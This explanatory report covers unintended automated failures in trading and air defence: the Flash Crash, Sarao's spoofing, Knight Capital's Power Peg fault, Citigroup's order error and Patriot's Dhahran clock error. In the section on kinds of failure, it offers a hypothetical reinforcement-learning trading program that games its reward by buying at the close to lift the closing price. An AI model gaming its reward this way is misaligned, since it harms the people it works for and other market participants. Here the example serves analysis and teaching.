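# Unintended consequences of AI in finance and defence, and how such failures are detected

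## What counts as an unintended AI failure in markets and in war

Trading firms and armed forces leave many of their fastest decisions to software. Trading programs post and withdraw share orders within fractions of a second, and air-defence computers classify radar tracks as friend or enemy while a crew watches. This usually goes well, but occasionally it does serious harm that nobody intended. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. In the 2026 war on Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab, and people still dispute how far AI targeting software contributed.

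A failure is unintended when the people who built, ran or ordered the system did not want the outcome. This excludes a trader who writes a program to rig a price and a commander who knowingly bombs civilians. Many of the failures covered here involve software that few people today would call AI, because much of the documented harm came from programs following hand-written rules.

### How an electronic market matches orders

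Most share trading runs through an order book, the exchange's computerised list of unfilled offers to buy or sell. Each limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, the lowest any seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) repeats a 2009 estimate that more than half of the world's financial markets work this way. When a new order arrives, the computer matches it with compatible orders on the other side, starting with the best price. If prices tie, most markets put displayed orders ahead of hidden ones, and then earlier orders ahead of later ones (Hasbrouck, *Limit order markets*, 2015).

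*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example with Microsoft shares. The best bid is $24.062 and the best ask is $24.069 when a buyer orders 2,000 shares at up to $24.08. The buyer gets 1,000 shares at $24.069, 500 at $24.07 and 200 at $24.08, and then no one else is selling at that price. The order for the remaining 300 shares becomes the new best bid, and the best ask is now $24.09, so one ordinary order has raised the ask by about two cents.

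Liquidity is how much anyone can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. An order moves the price less when more shares are waiting to be traded. *Market Structure Matters* (2021), from the American securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, says that wide price swings can themselves discourage people from trading. Liquidity can therefore fall just when sellers need it.

Much of it comes from market makers, traders who stand ready both to buy and to sell and who earn the spread. A market maker who buys 1,000 of those Microsoft shares at the bid and sells them at the ask makes seven dollars. The price could move against them between the two trades, so market makers withdraw and repost their orders all day. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described the business in detail in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). Firms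 that quote at many prices at once may cancel 90% or more of their orders, often within a second.

Many of today's market makers are high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. They rent space for their servers beside the exchange's computer to save microseconds, and they try to end the day holding almost nothing. In 2010 estimates typically put them at half of US share volume or higher. They had largely replaced the exchange specialists, who had formal duties to the market in return for their privileges, but they had no such duties themselves. The SEC asked whether their orders were "phantom liquidity" that would vanish under stress, though it also noted that share markets had kept working through the autumn of 2008. A decade later, the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that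 algorithms had improved liquidity in normal conditions but that some kinds may make bad moments worse.

### How software takes part in an attack

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, is the best-documented military example. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how it operates. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew add information from other sources and apply their rules of engagement. The decision to fire follows, and an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

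Classification is the step most likely to fail. The computer has a radar track and, with luck, a friend-or-foe signal, a coded radio reply that friendly aircraft send out. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since the aircraft's transmitter or the battery's receiver may have failed. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a case of this uncertainty. False alarms can also outnumber real attacks because friendly aircraft are so much more common than hostile missiles. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past for each hostile missile, and the computer mislabels one friendly aircraft in a hundred. It will raise ten false alarms for every real attack. When a false alarm leads to a launch, the result is friendly fire, an attack by a force on its own or allied personnel.

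A decision-support system gathers information and recommends actions, while a person formally decides. Typically the software searches satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages for objects of interest, checks them against databases, and produces a ranked list of candidate targets with locations. Staff officers review the list and a commander approves a strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written during the 2026 debate over American policy, points out that in the war in Iran AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires. An error at an early step, such as a wrong database entry, can therefore reach the commander as a tidy recommendation with no sign of where it came from. Partly for this reason, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington,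 argues that the software chain should count as a weapon system in its own right.

### Approving an action and supervising one

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which they call having a human "on the loop", or supervisory control. If the operator is too confused, distracted or slow to act, the battery therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode.

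The same hardware can often run with an operator either supervising it or approving each target. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet in 2023 its chief executive described a procedure in which the operator makes the final decision on each target, as Just Security recounts. Neither label guarantees much human control. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent more than 35 years working with the Patriot missile system, concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. People are poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds.

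American policy on autonomous weapons is looser than many people assume. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the official definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises. Before that update, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the policy neither banned such weapons nor required a human in the loop. An older version of the Department of Defense directive let supervised weapons choose targets other than people to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a further update within 90 days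 and annual reviews after that.

Nobody can approve each order when orders last less than a second, so people in trading firms mostly supervise the systems that place them. They set limits beforehand, watch the results, and keep a kill switch, a control that stops a system or cancels all its orders at once.

### Fixed rules, learning and agents

The record includes three kinds of software. A fixed-rule system follows rules written by people and does not learn from data. A learning system gets its behaviour from training, either on data or by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error, actions that earn more reward become more likely. An AI agent takes actions over several steps, such as placing a series of orders, without approval for each one. Most current AI agents run on learning systems, and defence companies now propose to use them for planning. Just Security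 reports that Scale AI calls this "agentic warfare".

The distinction between rule-based and learned programs is less clear in practice than in theory. *Monsters in the deep* (Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, cites a Dutch regulator's survey of trading firms. The firms used machine learning widely, but mostly in the form of linear and logistic regression, which learn from data but produce a short formula that anyone can read. Other firms used neural networks, which have thousands or billions of adjustable weights, but only to identify trading signals, which they then wrote into conventional software.

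### Four kinds of failure

In an implementation fault, the program does not do what its designers intended. Suppose an air-defence program should raise an alarm for anything below 3,000 feet, but the radar reports height in metres and nobody has written the conversion. The program would then raise an alarm for an airliner at 2,500 metres, which is above 8,000 feet. The broker Knight Capital's losses in 2012 began with a fault of this kind.

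In a specification failure, the system follows its instructions, but the instructions lead to an unwanted result. Suppose a firm uses reinforcement learning to train a trading program, and the reward is the value of the program's holdings at the closing price. After enough trials, the program buys heavily in the last minute of every day because that raises the closing price and therefore the reward. The code contains no errors, but the firm chose a reward that it mistakenly treated as a measure of profit.

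An interaction effect is harm caused by several systems acting on one another, even if each works as designed. Suppose ten market-making programs each follow a sensible rule of offering to trade half as many shares if the price drops 1% within a minute. One large sale pushes the price down 1%, and all ten cut back. The next sale is no bigger, but it meets fewer buy orders and pushes the price down 2%. Testing each program alone would not have revealed this problem.

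Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a hypothetical case, an officer near the end of a long shift has reviewed 79 recommended targets, all of them sound. The software labels the eightieth a convoy of rocket launchers, and the officer approves it in twenty seconds, although live video one click away shows water tankers. The software made the first mistake, as it generally does in such cases, and automation bias let that mistake get past the officer whose job was to catch it.

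These kinds overlap, and one accident may involve several. The Pentagon's 2012 directive instead sorted failures by cause. According to a summary at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the causes included human error, malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. Sorting by the gap between intention and result makes it easier to compare a trading loss with a shot-down aircraft. Hall similarly divides neural network failures into cases where the model fails to do what it was asked and cases where the request was a mistake. A network that mislabels an image counts as an implementation failure, though there may be no faulty line of code for a programmer to fix.

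### What old failures tell about new systems

Hawley complains that promoters of new automation dismiss the older record because the technology has improved. He agrees that it has, but answers that the hardest problems with Patriot concerned the people left to watch it, and a better computer does not give its operator a longer attention span. This is persuasive for automation bias. The older record also remains relevant to interaction effects, since the price falls just as far whether a programmer wrote the selling rule or a training run produced it, and to misspecified goals, since people still find it difficult to write down what they actually want.

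Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was built or trained for and those it meets in use, is older than machine learning. Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where anything incoming was probably hostile. Patriot operates in crowded airspace at lower altitudes, where that assumption is less reliable. A machine-learning system has the same problem when its data doesn't cover the conditions it meets, and researchers quoted by Brookings expect the battlefield always to vary more than the sample engineers used to train and test it.

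The inference is much weaker for the fault inside the machine, because investigators can read a fixed rule and say which condition fired, but often cannot do this with a neural network. Hall recalls a 2014 experiment in which researchers altered the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for people to notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with great confidence. He asks whether a tiny change in prices could similarly flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell", with nobody able to tell an error from a real discovery. He was describing possible future systems, and said in May 2024 that trading firms were being cautious with them. Fixed-rule disasters provide little evidence on his question and no failure rate for learning systems, which may well do better in the ambiguous situations that hand-written rules handle badly. An AI agent adds another unknown, because it works out its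 own intermediate steps and there may be no list of them to check beforehand.

### Why study the two together

Finance and defence have four difficulties in common. Events can move faster than the people in charge can respond. Opponents adapt, so a system that passed its tests last year may face different behaviour now. Rival traders probe the order book for large orders to exploit, and enemies jam, hide and deceive. Firms guard their strategies and armies classify theirs, so outsiders learn little from a near miss. The harm also falls on people who never chose to use the system, such as ordinary savers or families living near a target.

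Both sectors are also prone to monoculture, in which many users rely on the same or similar models and their errors coincide. The SEC worried in 2010 that trading firms with similar strategies could all lose money at once and destabilise the whole market. An army that fields one type of battery everywhere takes on a comparable risk, since all its batteries would share the same flaws.

The differences between markets and war matter just as much for reading the evidence. An exchange can cancel trades made at absurd prices, and a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when prices move beyond a set limit, gives people time to think. Money can compensate for many of the remaining losses, whereas a military strike cannot be undone. Exchanges also keep a time-stamped record of every order, so investigators can reconstruct a failure almost message by message. A military inquiry may have to work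 from classified logs and wreckage, and the force that fired often runs it. Markets also open every weekday and produce plenty of data on normal operation, while air-defence crews may go years without a real engagement.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Official investigators can demand records and testimony, and they come closest to establishing what caused a particular failure. But they examine only failures that became public scandals, so their findings do not show how often failures happen. Contested cases from recent wars show which tools armies use and roughly how, but the people who know the cause have strong reasons to keep quiet. Surveys and incident registers count only what firms and governments notice and choose to report. Theory can explain why a type of failure should be expected and why it is hard to foresee, but not how often it occurs. In a simulation, researchers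 can change one feature at a time and rerun the same day, which is impossible in a real market, although the traders are artificial and designed by the researchers themselves. Experiments with human volunteers and language models can isolate a tendency such as automation bias. However, volunteers know that nobody will die, and a result for one language model may not hold for its successor.

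## Official investigations of trading failures

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is probably the most closely studied trading failure, and people still disagree about its cause. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated it together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their full findings to 30 September 2010, less than five months after the crash. Economists have since re-examined the trading records, and US prosecutors have secured the conviction of a London trader whom the authorities held partly responsible.

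### How the Flash Crash unfolded

The fall began in a futures contract called the E-mini. A futures contract fixes a price now for a deal that settles later, and the E-mini's value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 that afternoon. The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and its price generally moves a moment before share prices do.

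Worsening economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010), and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The staff did not name the company. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, and later researchers have treated the identification as settled.

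The company sold through a program that targeted 9% of the volume the whole market had traded in the previous minute. *The Flash Crash* quotes the staff's description of the program as selling "without regard to price or time". Because the target depended on volume, the program sold faster whenever other people traded faster, for whatever reason, although a seller who makes up a small part of the trading should not disturb the price much. The staff found that the same company had once spread a similar sale over the day, using some manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May.

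At first there were enough buyers, including high-frequency traders, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between nearly identical products. The arbitrageurs bought cheap E-minis and simultaneously sold either SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 shares, or the shares themselves. This carried the selling pressure from the futures market in Chicago into the stock market.

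High-frequency traders did not want to keep the contracts, so they quickly resold them, often to one another. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all volume, but the staff found that their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The fund's program treated this volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling, even though the contracts were not reaching buyers who wanted to own them.

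By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and other traders had stopped replacing buy orders as they were filled. At 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Terrence Duffy, the exchange's chairman, told the Senate that in the last half-second several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts and the price dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%. Duffy (2010) added that the spread, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points for less than a millisecond.

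This triggered an automatic safeguard at the CME that halts trading when the next trades would be too far from recent prices. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. It then held a short auction to set a new price and reopened the market at 2:45:33. The price steadied and began to climb, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the fall.

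Many individual shares had their worst minutes after the E-mini had started to recover. Small investors often leave stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a chosen level. The general fall triggered many of these orders at once, when few people were still offering to buy. Some orders reached stub quotes, which market makers post only to meet a formal duty to quote, at prices where nobody expects to trade. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

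The fund's program and the stop-loss orders both followed fixed rules, and no investigator reported that either had malfunctioned. The program's part in the event was a specification failure, because it followed instructions that left out price and time. The rest was an interaction effect among thousands of traders and programs. Some of the high-frequency programs may have used statistical learning, but their owners keep the designs secret, and nobody has needed to invoke learning to explain what happened.

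### Was one large order enough?

Waddell & Reed said in May 2010 that it had been one of perhaps 250 firms trading at the time, so it seemed odd to single out its order. According to the staff's own timeline, the program sold 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and most of the other 40,000 while it was rising, and did not finish until about 2:51. If the selling pushed the price down before 2:45, it is unclear why it did not do so afterwards.

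Buyers had probably come back, so the order can have been a cause of the crash without being enough to cause one on its own. Nanex, a company that sells market data, made a different objection, that the fund's program only placed orders that waited for a buyer. But Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen, two economists with access to the fund's own trading data, found that about half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available.

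Aldrich and colleagues tested the official account on better data than the staff had published. They obtained every change to the ten best price levels on each side of the E-mini book, timed to the millisecond, and concluded that the data were consistent with a large sale executed clumsily in an already unsettled market. They also compared the day with 9 August 2011, when markets were under similar stress and the CME handled its highest message traffic up to then. The two price paths look much alike for the same hour of the afternoon, but there was no crash in 2011, so heavy electronic traffic in a stressed market is not enough to cause one.

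The researchers also built a simulation in which the risk of a crash depended on the ratio of fast traders using up liquidity to slower investors trading on the prospects of a company or the economy. When the slower investors left, prices could fall a long way without any news. The researchers say other models might also fit the data, and a model built after the event to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the same thing happened in the real market.

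### What the high-frequency traders did

Much of the public anger in 2010 was about high-frequency trading. Kirilenko and colleagues were well placed to examine it because all four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and they could see which account was on each side of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They searched the more than 15,000 accounts that had traded for those that bought and sold all day while holding very little. They chose these accounts using only data from the three days before the crash, so that behaviour during the crash could not affect the selection. They labelled the 16 busiest high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200 on an average day, market makers.

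The 16 accounts handled about a third of all trading on the ordinary days, but they had little capacity to hold contracts. Their combined position never went much above 4,000 contracts during the four days, and the market makers' never went above 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. Even if every short-term trader had bought up to its usual limit, most of that gap would have remained. Traders the researchers called opportunistic, many of them probably arbitrageurs, bought most of the excess contracts.

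The main finding is that the high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour on 6 May. Their holdings followed second-by-second price movements in the same statistical pattern as on the three previous days, while the slower market makers' pattern changed. In ordinary trading, a market maker steadies the price by buying as it falls and selling as it rises, but the high-frequency traders tended to buy just before a rise and sell just before a fall. The researchers write on the London School of Economics business blog that these traders are not simply an electronic version of the old market makers.

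In an earlier draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The published version of 2017 instead emphasises that these traders' pattern of trading did not change, and it makes no claim about cause because prices and holdings affect each other. The two findings can both be true. Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought minutes earlier, while prices fell considerably further. Selling again within minutes is routine for such firms and usually does no harm because someone else is buying, but on 6 May it added to the pressure in a market with hardly any buyers left.

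The study should not count as independent support for the official account, because the staff based part of that account on an early version of the study. Its data also cover only completed trades and omit orders that traders placed and then withdrew. Those orders became important in 2015, when the authorities offered a new explanation.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

Navinder Singh Sarao traded E-minis on his own account from London. On 21 April 2015 British police arrested him at the request of the US Department of Justice, and the CFTC (2015) announced charges that his conduct had "contributed to the market conditions" behind the crash. The main charge was spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel. Many trading programs compare the number of buy and sell orders in the book and predict that the price will fall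 when sell orders greatly outnumber buy orders. A trader can exploit this by posting large sell orders, buying when the price dips, and then cancelling the sell orders.

In June 2009 Sarao asked for help in altering an off-the-shelf trading platform so that it would cancel an order if the market price came close, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015). The resulting program placed four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices, at least three or four steps above the best ask, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to trade with them. When the market moved, the program moved the orders too. On twelve days that the CFTC selected, he cancelled more than 99% of these orders without a trade. They averaged 504 contracts each, compared with seven for other people's orders.

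On the day of the crash he ran the program from 12:17 p.m. to 2:40 p.m. Eastern time. For most of that time it kept 3,000 contracts on offer, and later 3,600, worth between $170 million and $200 million and making up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders. By 2:40 his orders almost equalled all the buy orders combined. He also placed 135 large orders by hand between 1:33 and 2:45, and cancelled 132 of them before anyone traded against them. The E-mini fell by about 3.6% while the program was running, and the CFTC attributed part of the fall to him.

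The timing casts doubt on the idea that Sarao caused the crash. The CFTC's complaint dates the sharp fall from 2:41, about a minute after he switched his program off. The CFTC also alleged that on other days the price usually recovered once he switched it off. His manual orders continued through the fall, but he typically cancelled such orders within two seconds. Sarao kept his sell orders several steps away from the best price. Aldrich and colleagues measured how prices moved after sell orders built up at that distance and found little or no effect. They judged it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash.

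The researchers could not entirely rule out an effect from his orders. If some trading programs were tracking large orders deep in the book, and if what they detected led ordinary investors to leave the market, his orders might have helped to empty it before 2:40. No one outside those firms knows what their programs were tracking. His orders might also have had a larger effect in a fragile market than on the sample days the researchers used to estimate the normal effect.

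Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a parallel civil settlement, he admitted the CFTC's allegations, including that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book on the day of the crash. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). His admission is good evidence of what he did and intended, but much weaker evidence of how the market would have behaved without him, which he was in no position to know. He also had strong reasons to settle. The original 22 criminal counts carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he received one year of home detention after prosecutors praised his help in catching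 other market cheats.

Sarao's spoofing was deliberate, but nothing suggests that he wanted or expected a crash, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that no one could have foreseen one. His program followed fixed rules and worked as he intended.

The official account explains the most. It identifies an unusually large sale and gives a reason for its speed, and the audit-trail study explains why the usual short-term traders could not absorb it. Sarao's orders may help to explain why the market was already so lopsided when the sale began, but not why the market collapsed after 2:41. It is still worrying that the explanation regulators published in 2010 gave him no role, although his orders had made up at least a fifth of the visible sell orders for more than two hours. The CFTC says he used the layering program on at least 442 trading days.

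### Did the pause end the crash?

CME Group (2010) argued that its five-second pause gave traders time to enter and change orders, and that this led to the rally. The exchange was praising its own safeguard, but the timing is consistent with its claim, since the price stopped falling at the pause and started to recover almost as soon as trading resumed.

Aldrich and colleagues also noticed delays in the public feed that traders use to follow share prices, which combines reports from all the exchanges. From the start of the crash, some reports of trades in SPY reached the feed later and later, so old prices appeared among the new ones. At about the time of the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, the point at which the rules required a label marking these trades as late. The recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have stopped buying because they could not tell which prices were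 current, and returned when the labels made this clear. Or the delays may simply have been a symptom of frantic trading. The researchers call their observations preliminary and accept that the pause might have been necessary even if it was not sufficient. With only one crash to study, there is no way to separate the effects of the pause and the labels, which came so close together.

### Knight Capital and the code nobody removed

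Knight Capital's failure is much easier to explain because one firm's software caused it and the SEC traced the fault to particular pieces of code. In 2012 Knight was one of the largest US brokers, handling about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million from one morning's trading. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

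The fault was in Knight's router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller orders for the various exchanges. To buy 1,000 shares, for example, the router might send out five orders for 200 shares each, and it has to count the shares bought so that it stops at 1,000. The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 programmers moved the counting step to an earlier point in the code, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg, and the defect had no effect for seven years because nobody switched the function on.

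In the summer of 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code for the router. To activate it, they reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. This would have been safe if the new code had replaced the old on every server. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages, but missed one. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

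When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which began buying and selling without tracking whether the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that they were complete, but it could not pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million. The SEC's order gives the 4 million as completed trades, which is close to 1,500 a second, while its press release gives it as orders sent. Both put the total traded at more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning them.

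The failure also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they should have, while others got better ones. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes and the price moved by over 10%. Eleven months later, Knight merged with GETCO, another trading firm.

Power Peg followed fixed rules and did not learn. It failed because of an implementation fault, and interaction effects played little part. Automation matters here because of its speed, since a clerk who misunderstood when to stop buying would have made only a few bad trades before a colleague noticed.

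### The warnings Knight had

Knight could have caught the error an hour and a half before it cost anything. From about 8:01 a.m., some customers' orders for trading before the official opening caused one of Knight's internal systems to send automatic emails, 97 of them by 9:30. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", referring to a function the firm had not used for nine years. But Knight had not designed them as alarms. The staff who received them generally did not read them, and no one used them to diagnose the problem after the opening. The SEC does not say how many similar emails arrived on a normal morning. That number would help show how easy the warning was to miss.

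Senior staff saw that something was wrong when trading began. Knight's main risk tool, PMON, showed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, where the firm temporarily put trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. PMON only displayed positions after the trades had happened and could not stop new orders. It sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong that morning. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones were coming from.

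The technical team then had to find the fault while the router was still trading. They reasonably suspected the new code, since the trouble had started on its first day, and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made matters much worse, because the old Power Peg code was still on those servers and the flag now activated it there as well. Knight had no written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

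Knight had other safeguards. The router would not send an order priced more than 9.5% away from the best available price, but this check did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had. One of the firm's trading groups had a control that automatically shut down some strategies if they lost too much money, but it did not apply to these orders.

An SEC rule that took effect in July 2011 required brokers to have controls to prevent mistaken orders and keep total trading within set limits. Knight's compliance staff responded largely by listing the firm's existing controls and confirming that they worked. They did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A smaller accident in October 2011 might have prompted that question. After a weekend test, one trading desk kept using the test data on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system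 and added an item to a checklist, but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

The SEC argued that either a simple second check of the servers or treating the emails as alerts could have prevented the incident. This is fairly convincing, even allowing for hindsight, because other groups at Knight already had written procedures for releasing code. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty and said the case was the first it had brought under the new rule. The penalty was small compared with the loss, which had already given every other trading firm a strong reason to check its own servers.

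### Citigroup and Two Sigma

In May 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervise banks in the United Kingdom, published notices on a trading error at Citigroup. On 2 May 2022 a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered the order wrongly and created a basket worth $444 billion. A warning appeared in front of the trader, who could have acted on it. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but passed the remaining $189 billion to a program designed to sell it gradually over the day. The program had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges by the time the trader cancelled the order.

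A pop-up window warned the trader before the order went out, but it contained hundreds of separate alerts, and he could dismiss it without scrolling through them. The bank had no control that would reject the whole basket, even though it was thousands of times larger than he intended. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million. This was a specification failure because fixed-rule software carried out a mistaken instruction, though the mistake lay in a single order and not in the program's design. It was almost the opposite of automation bias, since the trader clicked past a correct warning that was buried among many others.

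According to an SEC order of January 2025, employees at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades using statistical models, had recognised by March 2019 that weaknesses in how the firm protected its models could harm clients' returns. The firm did not deal with the problem until August 2023. In the meantime one employee altered more than a dozen models without permission, and Two Sigma made investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made. It repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had suffered and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

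This is the closest of the four cases to modern AI, since models of this type get at least part of their behaviour from data. However, the harm came from a person changing the settings, which the firm had not restricted, and not from learning. It fits best as an implementation fault, because the models in use were no longer the ones the firm had approved. The change was deliberate, although the firm had not wanted it. Such a fault can go unnoticed for years, because an altered model keeps making plausible investments and its results can look like ordinary good or bad luck. Knight's router, by contrast, produced impossible positions within minutes.

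None of these investigations documents a loss caused by an AI agent, and Knight's was not an early example of one. But an agent could send its orders through a router like Knight's, and its supervisors could also leave emails unread and rely on slow displays.

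## Official investigations of air-defence failures

### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) interviewed the Army's software staff and checked their explanation against the program's code. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a rounding error in the battery's control computer, which had been running for over 100 hours without a restart.

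When the radar picks up something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The system then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a small area around that point. If the object turns up inside the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud and the battery can engage it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system discards the echo of a real Scud.

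The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by one tenth, which has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer could keep only 24 binary digits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every tick. The clock ticked 36,000 times an hour, and the error grew until someone restarted the system. The auditors assumed a missile speed of about two kilometres a second, at which a small error in time became a large error in position.

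| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which took about 20 hours. At that rate, the shift after 100 hours was about 250%.

This was an implementation fault in a fixed-rule system, and it became deadly because the Army was using Patriot in a new way. Engineers had designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and they expected crews to move the batteries every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries mostly stayed in one place, and their targets flew more than twice as fast.

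The Israelis had noticed the problem two weeks earlier. Their commanders used data recorders on their Patriots, while American commanders had decided against them because they feared the recorders would cause a shutdown. On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for that long. They confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. However, they never used the Israeli data to calculate when the system would become useless, although simple proportion gives 20 hours.

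On 21 February the office warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport, which is believable. But a restart took only 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. If the office had told crews to restart every few hours, the gate would have stayed close to its target. Nobody knows whether the battery would then have hit the Scud. Hawley, the engineering psychologist, declines to discuss how well Patriot performed against Scuds in that war.

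### How Patriot shot down two friendly jets

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Army's boards of inquiry produced classified reports, so most of the public record comes from two other reviews. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, published a short summary of its classified study. The Army Research Laboratory examined the human side of the accidents at the request of the general in charge of air-defence training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) presents the laboratory's findings. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.

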